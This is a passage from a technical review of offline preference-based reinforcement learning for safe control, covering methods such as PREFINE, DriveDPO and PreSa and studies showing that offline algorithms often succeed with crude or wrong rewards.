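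The squared loss suits a threshold rule. If every safe trip beats every unsafe one and the rule makes no other comparisons, two score levels that differ by 1/(2β) meet every target exactly. A full ranking is harder to fit. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all three gaps have the same target, but the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two. The loss is lowest when the two smaller gaps are two thirds of the target and the larger one is four thirds.

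IPO still controls only the ratio between two options' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that it doesn't keep each probability close to the reference policy's. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three options in which the data compare only two. A policy can meet IPO's target for those two exactly and put most of its probability on the third. If the reference policy never chooses the third option, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

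SLiC-HF, one of the methods that *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* compares, combines a preference loss with an imitation term that acts on the probabilities themselves. The preference loss drops to zero once the margin reaches a set size. The imitation term is the cross-entropy between the reference policy and the new one, which penalises the new policy for making any of the reference policy's usual choices rare. If the reference policy takes the rejected route half the time, cutting that route's probability to one in a million adds 6.2 to the cross-entropy, even if all the lost probability goes to the preferred route. Increasing the margin beyond 5 lowers DPO's loss by less than 0.01, so even a lightly weighted imitation term stops the margin from growing without limit.

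Imitating only the preferred trips gives weaker protection. It keeps their probability from shifting to unseen actions, but it does not limit how far the probability of the rejected trips can fall, so the margin between the two can still grow. PREFINE, whose labels come from a rule, also combines its preference loss with a second term.

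## Preference labels written as rules, with a safety case in detail

A program can apply a written rule to thousands of trips in seconds, but the log has to contain whatever the rule refers to. Researchers mostly use four kinds of rule in control tasks:

| Rule | Example for the van | What the log must record |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | A trip that delivered the parcel beats one that did not | The outcome of each trip |
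| Threshold | A trip with a total cost below 40 beats one at 40 or above | The total cost or return of each trip, or at least whether it crossed the threshold |
| Ranking by score | The trip with the higher return beats the other | A score for every trip, calculated the same way each time |
| Constraint violation | A trip without a collision beats a trip with one | Every collision, or enough sensor data to detect collisions afterwards |

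Most of the experiments below use the DSRL benchmark, which *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced with more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. For every step, DSRL stores the observations before and after, the action, the reward, the cost, and two markers for whether the run ended there or ran out of time. A researcher can add up the rewards or costs and apply a threshold or a ranking. A rule based on success would need another field, because a run can end without succeeding.

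In robotics, a person often has to judge success. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes APO, a method for robots that act on images and written instructions. APO penalises failure-prone trajectories, but it relies on human feedback to identify them.

A delivery company's log probably doesn't record a cost for each step either. An engineer would have to calculate it first, for example by comparing the van's recorded speed with the speed limit on a map, and any mistake in the map would carry over into the labels. DSRL includes a filter that imitates bad records by making some high-cost trajectories look low-cost and high-reward. When researchers altered up to 10 per cent of the high-cost trajectories, several offline algorithms performed much worse.

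A threshold rule needs only one yes-or-no answer per trip. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses 200 such answers per task to check how many unsafe trajectories remain in a training set. A ranking needs a number for every trip but gives more comparisons. A threshold that splits 120 trips into groups of 100 and 20 orders 2,000 pairs, whereas a full ranking orders 7,140.

Rules written for whole trips need adjusting before they can label shorter clips. Gong and colleagues scale the cost limit in proportion to the clip's length, so with a limit of 40 for 1,000 steps, a clip of 50 steps may cost at most 2. If every clip in a trip stays within its limit, so does the trip, but a safe trip can still contain an unsafe clip. For example, a trip that costs only 5 in total is safe, but if all of that cost comes from one near miss, the clip containing it exceeds the limit of 2.

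Combining two rules can also produce poor policies. Gong and colleagues tested a label of +1 for clips that were both safe and higher in reward than their partner, and −1 for all others. The resulting policies earned an average normalised reward of only 0.06 on four tasks from the Bullet simulator, where 1 is the highest return in the benchmark. Gong and colleagues explain that many of the clips labelled +1 had low rewards and were only slightly better than their partners.

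### A written safety score in driving

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, trained a driving policy on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real sensor recordings. The policy plans four seconds ahead by choosing among 8,192 fixed paths. A simulator can score any of these paths against the recorded scene, although the other road users do not react to the car. The score is

$$S=N\times D\times\frac{5E+5T+2C}{12}$$

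where N stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, D for staying in the drivable area, E for progress, T for time to collision and C for comfort. Each is at most 1.

Shang and colleagues first trained the policy to match a mixture of this score and similarity to the human driver's path. They then built preference pairs as follows:

1. They sampled 1,024 candidate paths from the current policy.
2. They preferred the candidate with the highest mixture of safety score and similarity.
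3. Among the candidates with a safety score below 0.3, they rejected the one closest to the human driver's path.
4. They applied the DPO loss to this pair, along with terms that kept the policy close to the one from the first stage.

The third step, which teaches the policy to tell apart paths that look alike but differ in safety, also depends on where the threshold lies. A path with a zero for collisions or for leaving the road scores zero overall, so it can become the rejected example. A path with a zero for time to collision and full marks for everything else scores 7/12, or 0.58, so the method never treats it as unsafe, however close the car comes to another vehicle.

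Preference training raised the average score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. When Shang and colleagues instead rejected the candidate with the lowest combined safety and similarity score, the average reached only 89.3. The choice of which path to reject therefore accounted for more than half of the gain.

The test uses the same score as the labels, so the gain shows that the policy learned to follow the rule, but is weaker evidence that it drives more safely in general. On Bench2Drive, a separate benchmark in which the simulated car drives complete routes, the policy succeeded on 30.6 per cent of routes, compared with 30.0 per cent for the best competing method. Shang and colleagues do not report a Bench2Drive result without the preference stage.

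DriveDPO labels new paths that a simulator has to score, so it does not use only logged behaviour. The van company could do the same only if its logs were detailed enough to reconstruct the traffic around each van.

### How PREFINE builds its comparisons

PREFINE, the safety method from Verma and colleagues, also samples alternatives from the current policy. It applies the rule once, to the recorded trajectories, and infers labels for the alternatives without checking them against the rule.

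The method starts from a reference policy that earns high reward but often breaks the safety limit. Verma and colleagues obtain this policy by cloning high-reward trajectories from DSRL, regardless of cost. They use the cost threshold to divide the log into safe and unsafe trajectories. They take 100 preferred trajectories from the safe ones, spread over the top of the reward range, and 20 non-preferred trajectories from a group of 100 unsafe ones selected by cost. They use only 20 because they consider unsafe driving data hard to collect.

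The two groups usually differ widely in cost. For AntVelocity, in which a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, Verma and colleagues report a mean cost of 26 for the preferred trajectories and 225 for the non-preferred ones. Few trajectories are therefore close enough to the boundary for an error in the recorded cost to put them in the wrong group.

DPO needs two actions in the same state, but two trips rarely pass through exactly the same state. Verma and colleagues considered finding the nearest state in the opposite group and using the action taken there, but close matches are often missing, especially with only 20 unsafe trajectories. PREFINE instead keeps the recorded state and uses the current policy to generate another action.

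Suppose a van brakes early before a junction in a safe recorded trip. PREFINE labels early braking as the preferred action and whatever the current policy proposes, perhaps late braking, as the rejected one. If the recorded trip was unsafe, PREFINE labels the policy's proposal as preferred and the recorded action as rejected.

Write a⁺ for the preferred action, a⁻ for the rejected one and Δ for the difference between their log-ratios in the DPO loss. The PREFINE loss is then

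$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\left[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a^+|s)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\left[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\right]$$

The terms with log σ(βΔ) are the DPO loss. The term with λ is ordinary imitation and applies only to actions from safe trajectories. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of preferred trajectories and an equally large batch of non-preferred ones.
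2. At every recorded state, sample one action from the current policy.
3. Label the recorded action as preferred if its trajectory was safe and as rejected if it was unsafe, and give the sampled action the opposite label.
4. Calculate the loss over all these pairs and update the policy once. The reference policy stays fixed.

The alternatives change with the policy. Once the policy learns to brake early, its samples resemble the recorded action and the pair has little effect. Verma and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the comparisons always involve actions the policy might take.

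The loss also makes early training mostly imitation. At the start, Δ is zero for every pair, so each pair raises the log-probability of a⁺ and lowers that of a⁻ with a weight of β/2. The pushes on sampled actions cancel on average because the policy's probabilities sum to one, which leaves only the pushes on recorded actions. With the Safety Gym settings, β = 0.05 and λ = 1.6, the first update pulls the policy towards safe recorded actions with a weight of 1.625 and away from unsafe ones with a weight of 0.025. With the Bullet settings, β = 0.2 and λ = 1, the weights are 1.1 and 0.1.

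PREFINE therefore starts by cloning the 100 safe trajectories, with a slight push away from the 20 unsafe ones. This balance can shift later as Δ grows for some pairs and the weights become unequal.

### One label for every step

The cost rule labels a whole trajectory correctly, apart from errors in the record, but PREFINE applies that label to every step. Suppose each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost. A trip with a cost of 39 is safe under a threshold of 40, so PREFINE trains the policy to prefer the recorded action at every step, including the 39 spent speeding. A 1,000-step trip with a cost of 225 is unsafe, so PREFINE marks the recorded action as the worse choice at every step, including the 775 without a violation.

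The sampled actions add a second source of error. In an unsafe trip, the policy may propose something more dangerous than what the van did, and PREFINE still labels the proposal as preferred. Verma and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that the labels need to be right only on average over a trajectory, and that the imitation term limits the damage without removing it.

Verma and colleagues try to measure the noise by comparing the safety of recorded and sampled actions. Over the first 200,000 training steps, the share of "label mismatches" fell from about 70 to 62 per cent in the HalfCheetah running task and from about 54 to 38 per cent in the Walker task. When they took alternatives from the log where possible, the shares were higher, falling from about 90 to 75 per cent for HalfCheetah and from about 75 to 60 per cent for Walker. They conclude that sampling from the policy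 gives cleaner labels.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Verma and colleagues count a mismatch when the recorded behaviour is safe and the sampled alternative is unsafe, or the other way round. But a correct preference pair should contain a safe recorded action and an unsafe alternative, so a high share of mismatches could be a good sign. If a mismatch instead means that the assigned preference was wrong, 62 per cent of the HalfCheetah labels were still wrong after the improvement, which is worse than chance. Verma and colleagues also do not explain how they obtained the cost of actions that nobody took.

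Haroon and Fleming's experiments suggest why labels that are crude for single steps can still produce a safe policy. They trained policies on nine DSRL tasks with a method that gives more weight to recorded steps with better safety scores. Even when exact costs replaced learned scores, this method did not reliably produce safe policies. One of the two exact scores they tried led to costs of 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, against a limit of 20. Cloning only the trajectories whose total cost was within the limit gave safe policies on eight of the nine tasks.

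Their explanation is that safe behaviour often takes many steps. A van that avoids a cyclist may slow down, move out, pass and move back in. Weighting each step separately can strengthen some parts of this manoeuvre and weaken others. In a wider comparison on 15 tasks, cloning whole safe trajectories met the limit on 12, while cloning safe segments met it on two.

PREFINE gives every step in a trajectory the same label, so its imitation term copies complete manoeuvres. Copying complete manoeuvres may matter more than avoiding the few unsafe moments in them. However, Haroon and Fleming did not test PREFINE, and its preference term still acts on one step at a time.

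### Results on twelve tasks

Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on seven Safety Gym tasks and five Bullet tasks from DSRL. They used cost thresholds of 30, 40 and 50, five random seeds, and five different samples of labelled trajectories for each threshold. They trained the policies offline, then ran them in the simulator 100 times at each evaluation.

Cost in the table is the total cost divided by the threshold, so a policy is safe if its cost is at most 1. Reward is scaled between the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task.

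| Task | Reward, reference | Reward, PREFINE | Cost, reference | Cost, PREFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| CarGoal | 0.44 | 0.38 | 3.69 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.99 | 0.86 | 8.01 | 0.15 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.93 | 0.66 | 8.24 | 0.33 |
| PointGoal | 0.64 | 0.40 | 2.82 | 0.24 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 0.94 | 0.62 | 6.34 | 0.36 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.93 | 0.75 | 9.81 | 0.03 |
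| BallCircle | 0.89 | 0.71 | 3.73 | 0.35 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| CarRun | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| DroneRun | 0.84 | 0.57 | 6.77 | 0.42 |

The reference policy broke the limit on every task, and PREFINE met it on all but CarCircle. PREFINE lost no reward on AntVelocity, but reward fell on the other 11 tasks, by more than a quarter on six of them. Average reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65. Verma and colleagues describe the method as retaining expert-level performance, which is too generous for the table as a whole.

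Part of the loss in reward on BallRun probably comes from the labelled data. The preferred trajectories had a mean return of 276, against 1,022 for the non-preferred ones, so a policy that imitates the safe trajectories in this task will lose reward. This does not explain HopperVelocity, where reward fell from 0.93 to 0.66 even though the preferred trajectories had the higher mean return, 1,617 against 1,157.

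The appendix raises doubts about the Bullet labels. It lists safety limits between 40 and 140 for these five tasks, which do not match the thresholds of 30, 40 and 50 in the main text. On all five, the mean cost of the non-preferred trajectories is below the listed limit. For CarRun, the appendix gives a mean cost of 34.84 for both preferred and non-preferred trajectories. At least one of these two entries must be wrong, because under a threshold split every preferred trajectory has a lower cost than every non-preferred one, and the means cannot be equal.

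Fine-tuning with PREFINE took about 1.5 hours on Walker2dVelocity. SafeDICE, which learns to match the behaviour in safe data, and CPQ, which estimates long-run rewards and costs, each took more than 10 hours. PREFINE is faster mainly because it updates one network with one loss. It also starts from a policy already trained by behaviour cloning, and the 1.5 hours may not include that training.

Verma and colleagues also trained a version without the imitation term, which had a lower cost than the full method but a sharply lower return. They report a collapse "below 88%" within the first 10,000 steps but don't say what the percentage refers to. The DPO term alone constrains only the ratio between two actions' probabilities, so probability can drift away from rewarding behaviour.

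On the Walker task, higher values of λ, the strength of that term, gave both higher rewards and higher costs. λ values of 1.0 and 1.6 worked well, with β at 0.05 or 0.2.

### Does the missing reward model explain the gain?

PREFINE generally outperformed the methods that Verma and colleagues compared it with. The study cannot show that it did better because it avoided estimation errors, because none of the comparison methods clearly fits a reward or cost model to the same 120 labelled trajectories and then optimises it.

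CPQ learns to estimate long-run costs by Q-learning, not from preference labels. SafeDICE uses labelled and unlabelled trajectories in a different kind of objective. Behaviour cloning, another comparison method, uses only the preferred trajectories and estimates no reward. Each of these methods differs from PREFINE in several ways, including the starting policy and the training loss.

The remaining comparison method, PPL, might have provided the missing test. Verma and colleagues first describe it as direct preference learning that starts from the reference policy and has no imitation term, which would make it close to PREFINE without its anchor. But when discussing the results, they write that PREFINE avoids "learning a reward model explicitly (like PPL)", which implies that PPL does fit one. PPL's result on AntVelocity, for example, a reward of 0.90 at a cost of 0.66, could therefore show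 the effect of either removing the imitation term or fitting a reward model.

Cloning also performed surprisingly poorly. On AntVelocity, the policy cloned from the preferred trajectories had a reward of 0.81 and a cost of 4.23, although it was trained only on safe examples. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports 0.98 and 0.29 for cloning all the safe trajectories in that log, close to PREFINE's 0.93 and 0.13. The two studies used different thresholds and amounts of data, so the figures are not directly comparable. But since PREFINE's own loss starts out close to cloning, its large lead over cloning may come more from a weak baseline than from the preference term.

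A direct test would be to fit a cost model to PREFINE's 120 trajectories, use it to relabel the log, and then fine-tune the same reference policy on the relabelled log with the same imitation term. Any remaining difference in performance would be easier to attribute to the cost estimation.

Gong and colleagues' benchmark experiments come closer to this. They trained PreSa, their direct method, on 10,000 pairs of clips with rule-made labels. For comparison, they fitted reward and cost models to the labels and passed the results to the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), an offline method that can take a cost limit into account. They also ran CDT with the true rewards and costs, which separates the effect of estimation from the effect of the algorithm. These are the average rewards and costs, with costs again safe up to 1:

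| Method | Safety Gym, reward / cost | Bullet, reward / cost | MetaDrive driving, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, true rewards and costs | 0.52 / 1.24 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0.60 |
| CDT, fitted rewards and costs | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.39 / 1.28 |
| PreSa, no fitted models | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.44 |

Replacing the true numbers with fitted ones raised CDT's cost in all three groups of tasks. In the driving tasks, cost rose from 0.60 to 1.28, which accounts for most of the gap between fitted CDT and PreSa. In Safety Gym, the increase accounts for only about a third of the gap, because CDT exceeded the cost limit even with the true costs. Estimation error therefore did harm in these experiments, but the choice of training algorithm also mattered.

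In the Bullet tasks, PreSa's reward was about half that of CDT with fitted models, so some of its lower cost may come from being more cautious. Its labels encouraged caution, since a limit scaled down to each clip is stricter than a limit on the whole run. The Safety Gym averages favour direct training more, because PreSa's cost was about half that of fitted CDT and its reward was nearly the same.

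Gong and colleagues found the same ranking in their smaller driving study, where people supplied the labels and judged the resulting policies. The judges rated 85 per cent of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 63 per cent for CDT with fitted models, and also preferred PreSa on task completion. Each percentage is an average over two tasks, with ten drives per method on each of three seeds.

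## Why crude or wrong rewards often suffice on logged data

PREFINE and PreSa both did well with labels from a simple rule, but a good score on logged data does not prove that the labels were responsible. Offline algorithms sometimes produce good policies from rewards that carry no information about the task or even have the wrong sign.

### A benchmark audit

Shin and colleagues needed benchmarks that could test OPRL. They took 17 logs from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline data, and replaced every reward with either zero or the log's average reward. They tried four offline algorithms and published the results for Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), averaged over three training runs. These are some of the returns, measured with the true reward:

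| Log | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| Hopper, random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
| Maze2D, umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
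| Traffic merging, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |

Hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward without falling. A "medium" log comes from a half-trained policy and a "random" log from random actions. In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a fixed target.

The last column shows how much of the achievable gain depends on the reward. With T for the true-reward score and A, Z and U for the average-reward, zero-reward and random-policy scores, the formula is

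$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\max\left(T-\max(A,Z,U),\,0\right)}{T-\min(A,Z,U)}\times 100\%$$

For Maze2D-umaze, this gives (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5) = 47.9/54.9, or about 87 per cent. The ball in the log travels between random points, so imitating it doesn't lead to any particular target. Only five of the 17 logs reached Shin and colleagues' threshold of 20 per cent. The table lists 16.7 per cent for a kitchen task with mixed data, but the formula should give zero because the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3. Either percentage is below the threshold.

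AWR's update rule explains much of this. It imitates each recorded action with a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where R is the return that followed the action, V(s) is the usual return from that state, and β controls how sharply the weights differ. If every reward is zero, R and V(s) are both zero, every weight is 1, and AWR becomes behaviour cloning.

A constant positive reward is informative when runs can end early. A longer run collects more of it, so AWR gives more weight to actions that came before a long run. In Hopper, where a run ends when the robot falls, this amounts to the written rule "longer runs are better". On the random log, that rule alone matched the true reward (129.8 against 123.3), while cloning scored 29.1.

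Shin and colleagues also conclude that a trivial reward often gives expert performance when the log contains only expert data, but their scores support this only weakly. With the true reward, AWR scored lower on the expert log than on the medium log for both HalfCheetah (468 against 4,096) and Hopper (572 against 1,152). AWR evidently failed to learn from the expert logs, so the true and trivial rewards may have scored alike because training went badly with both. Each score also comes from only three runs. HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so the average and zero rewards should train nearly the same policy, yet on the mixed medium-expert log they scored 402 and 561.

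### Staying inside the log

Cloning can explain how a policy trained with zero reward matches the logged behaviour, but not how it could do better. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) attributes such cases to the pessimism of offline algorithms and illustrates the idea with a small grid containing a key and lava.

An agent earns 1 point for reaching the key, and loses 1 for touching lava and 0.01 for every other move. An episode has 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there. The log contains 100 copies of the best route to the key and 400 copies of a route into the lava, where the recording stops. Cloning copies the majority and ends up in the lava, with a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm, achieves the best possible return, 0.92, whether it is given the true rewards, zeros, random numbers or negated rewards.

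PEVI reaches this result as follows:

1. It works backwards from the last step and estimates the value of each recorded action from its reward and the value of the state that follows.
2. If the log contains no action for a state at a given time, PEVI assigns that state a very low value. The lava square gets this value because the recording stops there.
3. The route to the key continues to the last step, so it never passes through a state with this very low value.
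4. PEVI chooses the route with the higher value.

Suppose the pessimistic value is −10. With zero rewards, the lava route is worth −10 and the key route is worth 0. With negated rewards, touching lava earns 1 point, so the lava route is worth about −9. The key route is worth −0.92, so PEVI still chooses it. Without the pessimistic value, the negated rewards would make the lava route worth about 1, and PEVI would choose that route instead.

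Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\ \text{never leaving the states and actions in the log}$$

Here J̃(π) is the expected return under the logged reward, right or wrong. The proof relies on pessimism, which requires the policy to do well under every reward that agrees with the labels on logged steps, including one that imposes a huge penalty on all other steps. Li and colleagues prove the property for several algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI, which they use in their experiments. Cloning lacks this property because a cloned policy picks familiar actions one at a time, even when they lead to states where the logged data ends.

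Tien and colleagues trained their robot arm's policy online, without this constraint, which helps explain why the arm spun. Pessimistic training on a log without spinning would have strongly discouraged that behavior.

### Positive data bias

Staying close to the logged behaviour helps only if that behaviour is good. Suppose the van company puts a safety driver in every van, and the recording stops whenever the driver has to take over. Long recordings then contain mostly acceptable driving, and a policy that avoids situations where recordings stop will drive acceptably under almost any reward.

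Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias. Take a class of possible rewards, 𝓡̃, which need not include the true one. For each reward r̃ in the class, let Π(r̃) be the policies that solve the constrained problem above. Leaving aside a term for approximate solutions, the log is positively biased with strength 1/ε if

$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi(\tilde r)}\left[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

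where J is the true expected return and π\* the best policy. In words, whichever reward in the class someone attaches to the log, the best policy that stays inside it loses at most ε.

Their theorem has three main conditions, besides bounded rewards and some technical assumptions. The log must cover the best policy, it must be positively biased for the given class of rewards, and the algorithm must be pessimistic enough. With high probability, the learned policy's loss is then at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the pessimism and the amount of data increase. The policy also seldom leaves the logged states. So offline training can succeed if either the rewards are right or the log is positively biased. The theorem does not establish which logs have this bias, which is the main practical question.

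Several kinds of log have this bias. If the best policy produced the whole log, following that policy is the only way to stay within the logged data, so the bias is infinitely strong. Stopping bad runs early creates a length bias, as in the grid. Good average behaviour is not enough, however. If an expert very occasionally does something terrible, the log will contain those actions. Behaviour cloning will rarely copy them, but a policy trained on a wrong reward may choose them every time.

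The bias can also work against the user's intentions, and Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may then fail to produce the right behaviour. Suppose the van company's recorder timed out on slow trips, so that careful trips were cut short while hasty ones were recorded in full. A pessimistic algorithm could then favour haste however the company labelled the steps.

### Sixteen thousand agents

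To test this, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer. They used 15 D4RL locomotion logs and 15 sets of robot-arm data, and gave each log its true rewards, zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. In these results, 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert:

| Log | Algorithm | Cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
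|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | ATAC | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | ATAC | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | IQL | 26.7 | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | ATAC | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | CQL | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | ATAC | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
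| HalfCheetah, expert | ATAC | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper's medium log, all three wrong rewards beat both cloning and the true reward. A run's score in that log rises almost in proportion to its length, so the task is mostly to survive. Results on the expert logs also matched the theory's predictions. On the HalfCheetah expert log, all ATAC runs scored within about two points of each other, which supports Shin and colleagues' conclusion better than their own scores do.

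The Decision Transformer's scores barely changed with the rewards, staying between 62.4 and 63.5 on Hopper's medium dataset. Since it doesn't maximise a return, pessimism need not explain this stability.

The experiment makes wrong rewards look more useful than they would be in practice. Li and colleagues deleted the moments at which Hopper and Walker2d fall before training on wrong rewards, because otherwise a policy could stay within the logged data by falling over. The deletion gives the algorithm information about the task. On Hopper's random log, policies trained on negated rewards scored 30.5 and those trained on true rewards scored 5.6, but the true-reward score rose to 18.8 when the falls were deleted there too. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from the deletion.

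They also tuned most of the algorithms separately for each log and each kind of reward, trying up to four settings and keeping the one with the best true score. Someone with only wrong rewards and no simulator cannot choose settings this way.

### Where wrong rewards failed

A medium-replay log contains everything a policy did while it was learning, so it includes many ways to survive, only some of them good. On Hopper's medium-replay log, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 to 48.1 with negated rewards. IQL did worse with every wrong reward than cloning did. On Walker2d's medium-replay log, IQL fell from 57.7 with true rewards to 15.5 with zeros and 0.2 with negated rewards. Li and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible. Varied data make a better policy available, but finding it depends more on the reward.

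HalfCheetah cannot fall, and all its runs last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. On its medium log, ATAC scored 51.2 with true rewards and between 41.4 and 43.1 with wrong ones, about the same as cloning at 42.2. Staying inside that log amounts to imitation. On the medium-expert log, ATAC scored well below cloning without a useful reward, because mediocre and excellent runs last equally long.

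CQL collapsed on Walker2d with nearly every wrong reward, except on the expert log. It also collapsed with true rewards once Li and colleagues deleted the falls, scoring 2.1 on the medium log instead of 81.4. They suspect that training became unstable without markers for where runs end. These failures therefore show that CQL is fragile when the falls are deleted, but are weak evidence about how it handles a wrong reward. IQL also depended on the end markers. On the same log without falls, it scored 39.3 with true rewards and 62.8 with zero rewards.

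*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) also reports differences between algorithms. Zero reward labels disturbed training more for IQL and CQL than for BPPO, a method that gives more weight to actions with above-average returns. The paper suggests that errors accumulate in IQL and CQL because they build each value estimate on the next one. These results describe rewards during training, and the paper cautions that stable training does not guarantee a better policy.

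### Deleting unsafe steps

If a pessimistic algorithm keeps to the behaviour in its log, an engineer can make it safer by removing unsafe behaviour from the log. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 logs from DSRL. They deleted every step with a non-zero cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the remaining data, without giving either algorithm any cost information.

ATAC met the cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks. Li and colleagues compared it with the best specialised safety algorithm for each task in the benchmark's published results, which met the limit on seven. The specialised algorithms used the full log and knew the limit. Rewards were broadly similar, though each approach did clearly better on some tasks. On the four tasks in which a robot has to move in a circle, ATAC's costs were 2.8 to 6.0 times the limit. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary, and each ATAC score comes from the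 best of several settings, chosen by cost and reward in testing.

Here a written safety rule is used to filter the log, not as a reward or a preference label. The filter deletes single violating steps, whereas Haroon and Fleming clone only whole trajectories that meet the limit. The steps that lead up to a violation stay in the log, and a cloned policy would copy them. A pessimistic algorithm can learn to avoid them because they lead to where the data stop, though the circle tasks show that this does not always work.

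### Logs on which the reward matters

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new robot-arm logs on which wrong rewards should fail. For most of the logs, they trained an agent online with the true reward, stopped when it succeeded about half the time, and kept all the data it had collected. They then tested each log by training IQL on it with true, zero, random and negated rewards.

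In tests of the same robot closing a box, the effect of replacing true rewards with zeros depended heavily on the log. IQL trained on Li and colleagues' data succeeded 58 per cent of the time with true rewards and 54 per cent with zeros. That data came from an expert program with added noise, and marked each success as the end of a run. IQL trained on Choi and colleagues' log succeeded 93.4 per cent of the time with true rewards and 0.5 per cent with zeros.

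Choi and colleagues used eight of these logs to compare preference methods. A rule compared the true rewards of two segments, called close pairs ties, and supplied 500 labels per task. The averages below come from their per-task success rates:

| Training signal | Average of eight tasks | Sweep-into | Button-press | Drawer-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 86.1 | 78.8 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| Zero reward | 10.3 | 24.7 | 12.1 | 25.7 |
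| Ordinary fitted reward | 40.4 | 24.8 | 9.6 | 98.1 |
| DPPO, no reward model | 15.2 | 23.1 | 3.9 | 35.9 |
| LiRE, reward fitted to ranked lists | 74.8 | 49.1 | 67.2 | 99.4 |

Compared with the zero-reward row, the fitted reward added nothing on sweep-into, where the success rate was 24.8 per cent, and did slightly worse on the button task. Without that comparison, the 24.8 per cent could be mistaken for partial success.

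The table also reverses an earlier result, in which DPPO beat IQL with a fitted reward on An and colleagues' locomotion logs. Here DPPO averaged only five points more than a zero reward, while an ordinary fitted reward averaged 30 points more. Inverse preference learning, another method without a reward model, averaged 23.8. Choi and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves while proposing LiRE, which fits a reward, so their settings may explain some of the difference. But the result undercuts any general claim that direct training does better when labels come from a rule.

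Later work has partly adopted this precaution. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the same logs because policies cannot learn from them with random or constant rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a true-reward and a zero-reward score for every offline task. According to the paper, logs of only expert data make poor tests because the reward has little effect on what the algorithm learns, and logs of only random data do because it is hard to train a policy on them. In their study of reward-free representations, Yang and colleagues use logs from agents that explored without any reward, so the learned signal should have more influence on the resulting policy. The older logs are still used, for example in *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement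 Learning* (2025), which evaluates its rewards on D4RL locomotion and hand tasks.

Insensitivity to the reward also appears outside the standard benchmarks. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) tested a method that adapts glucose control to patients' labels, and simulated extreme mistakes by reversing the sign of some labels. Performance deteriorated significantly only when every label was wrong. The mistakes cannot simply have cancelled out, because a reward fitted to mostly reversed labels should favor the opposite of what patients prefer. The study suggests pessimism as a possible cause and considers the result good for safety. However, the same insensitivity could also limit how much a patient's preferences change the treatment.

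### A control for fair comparisons

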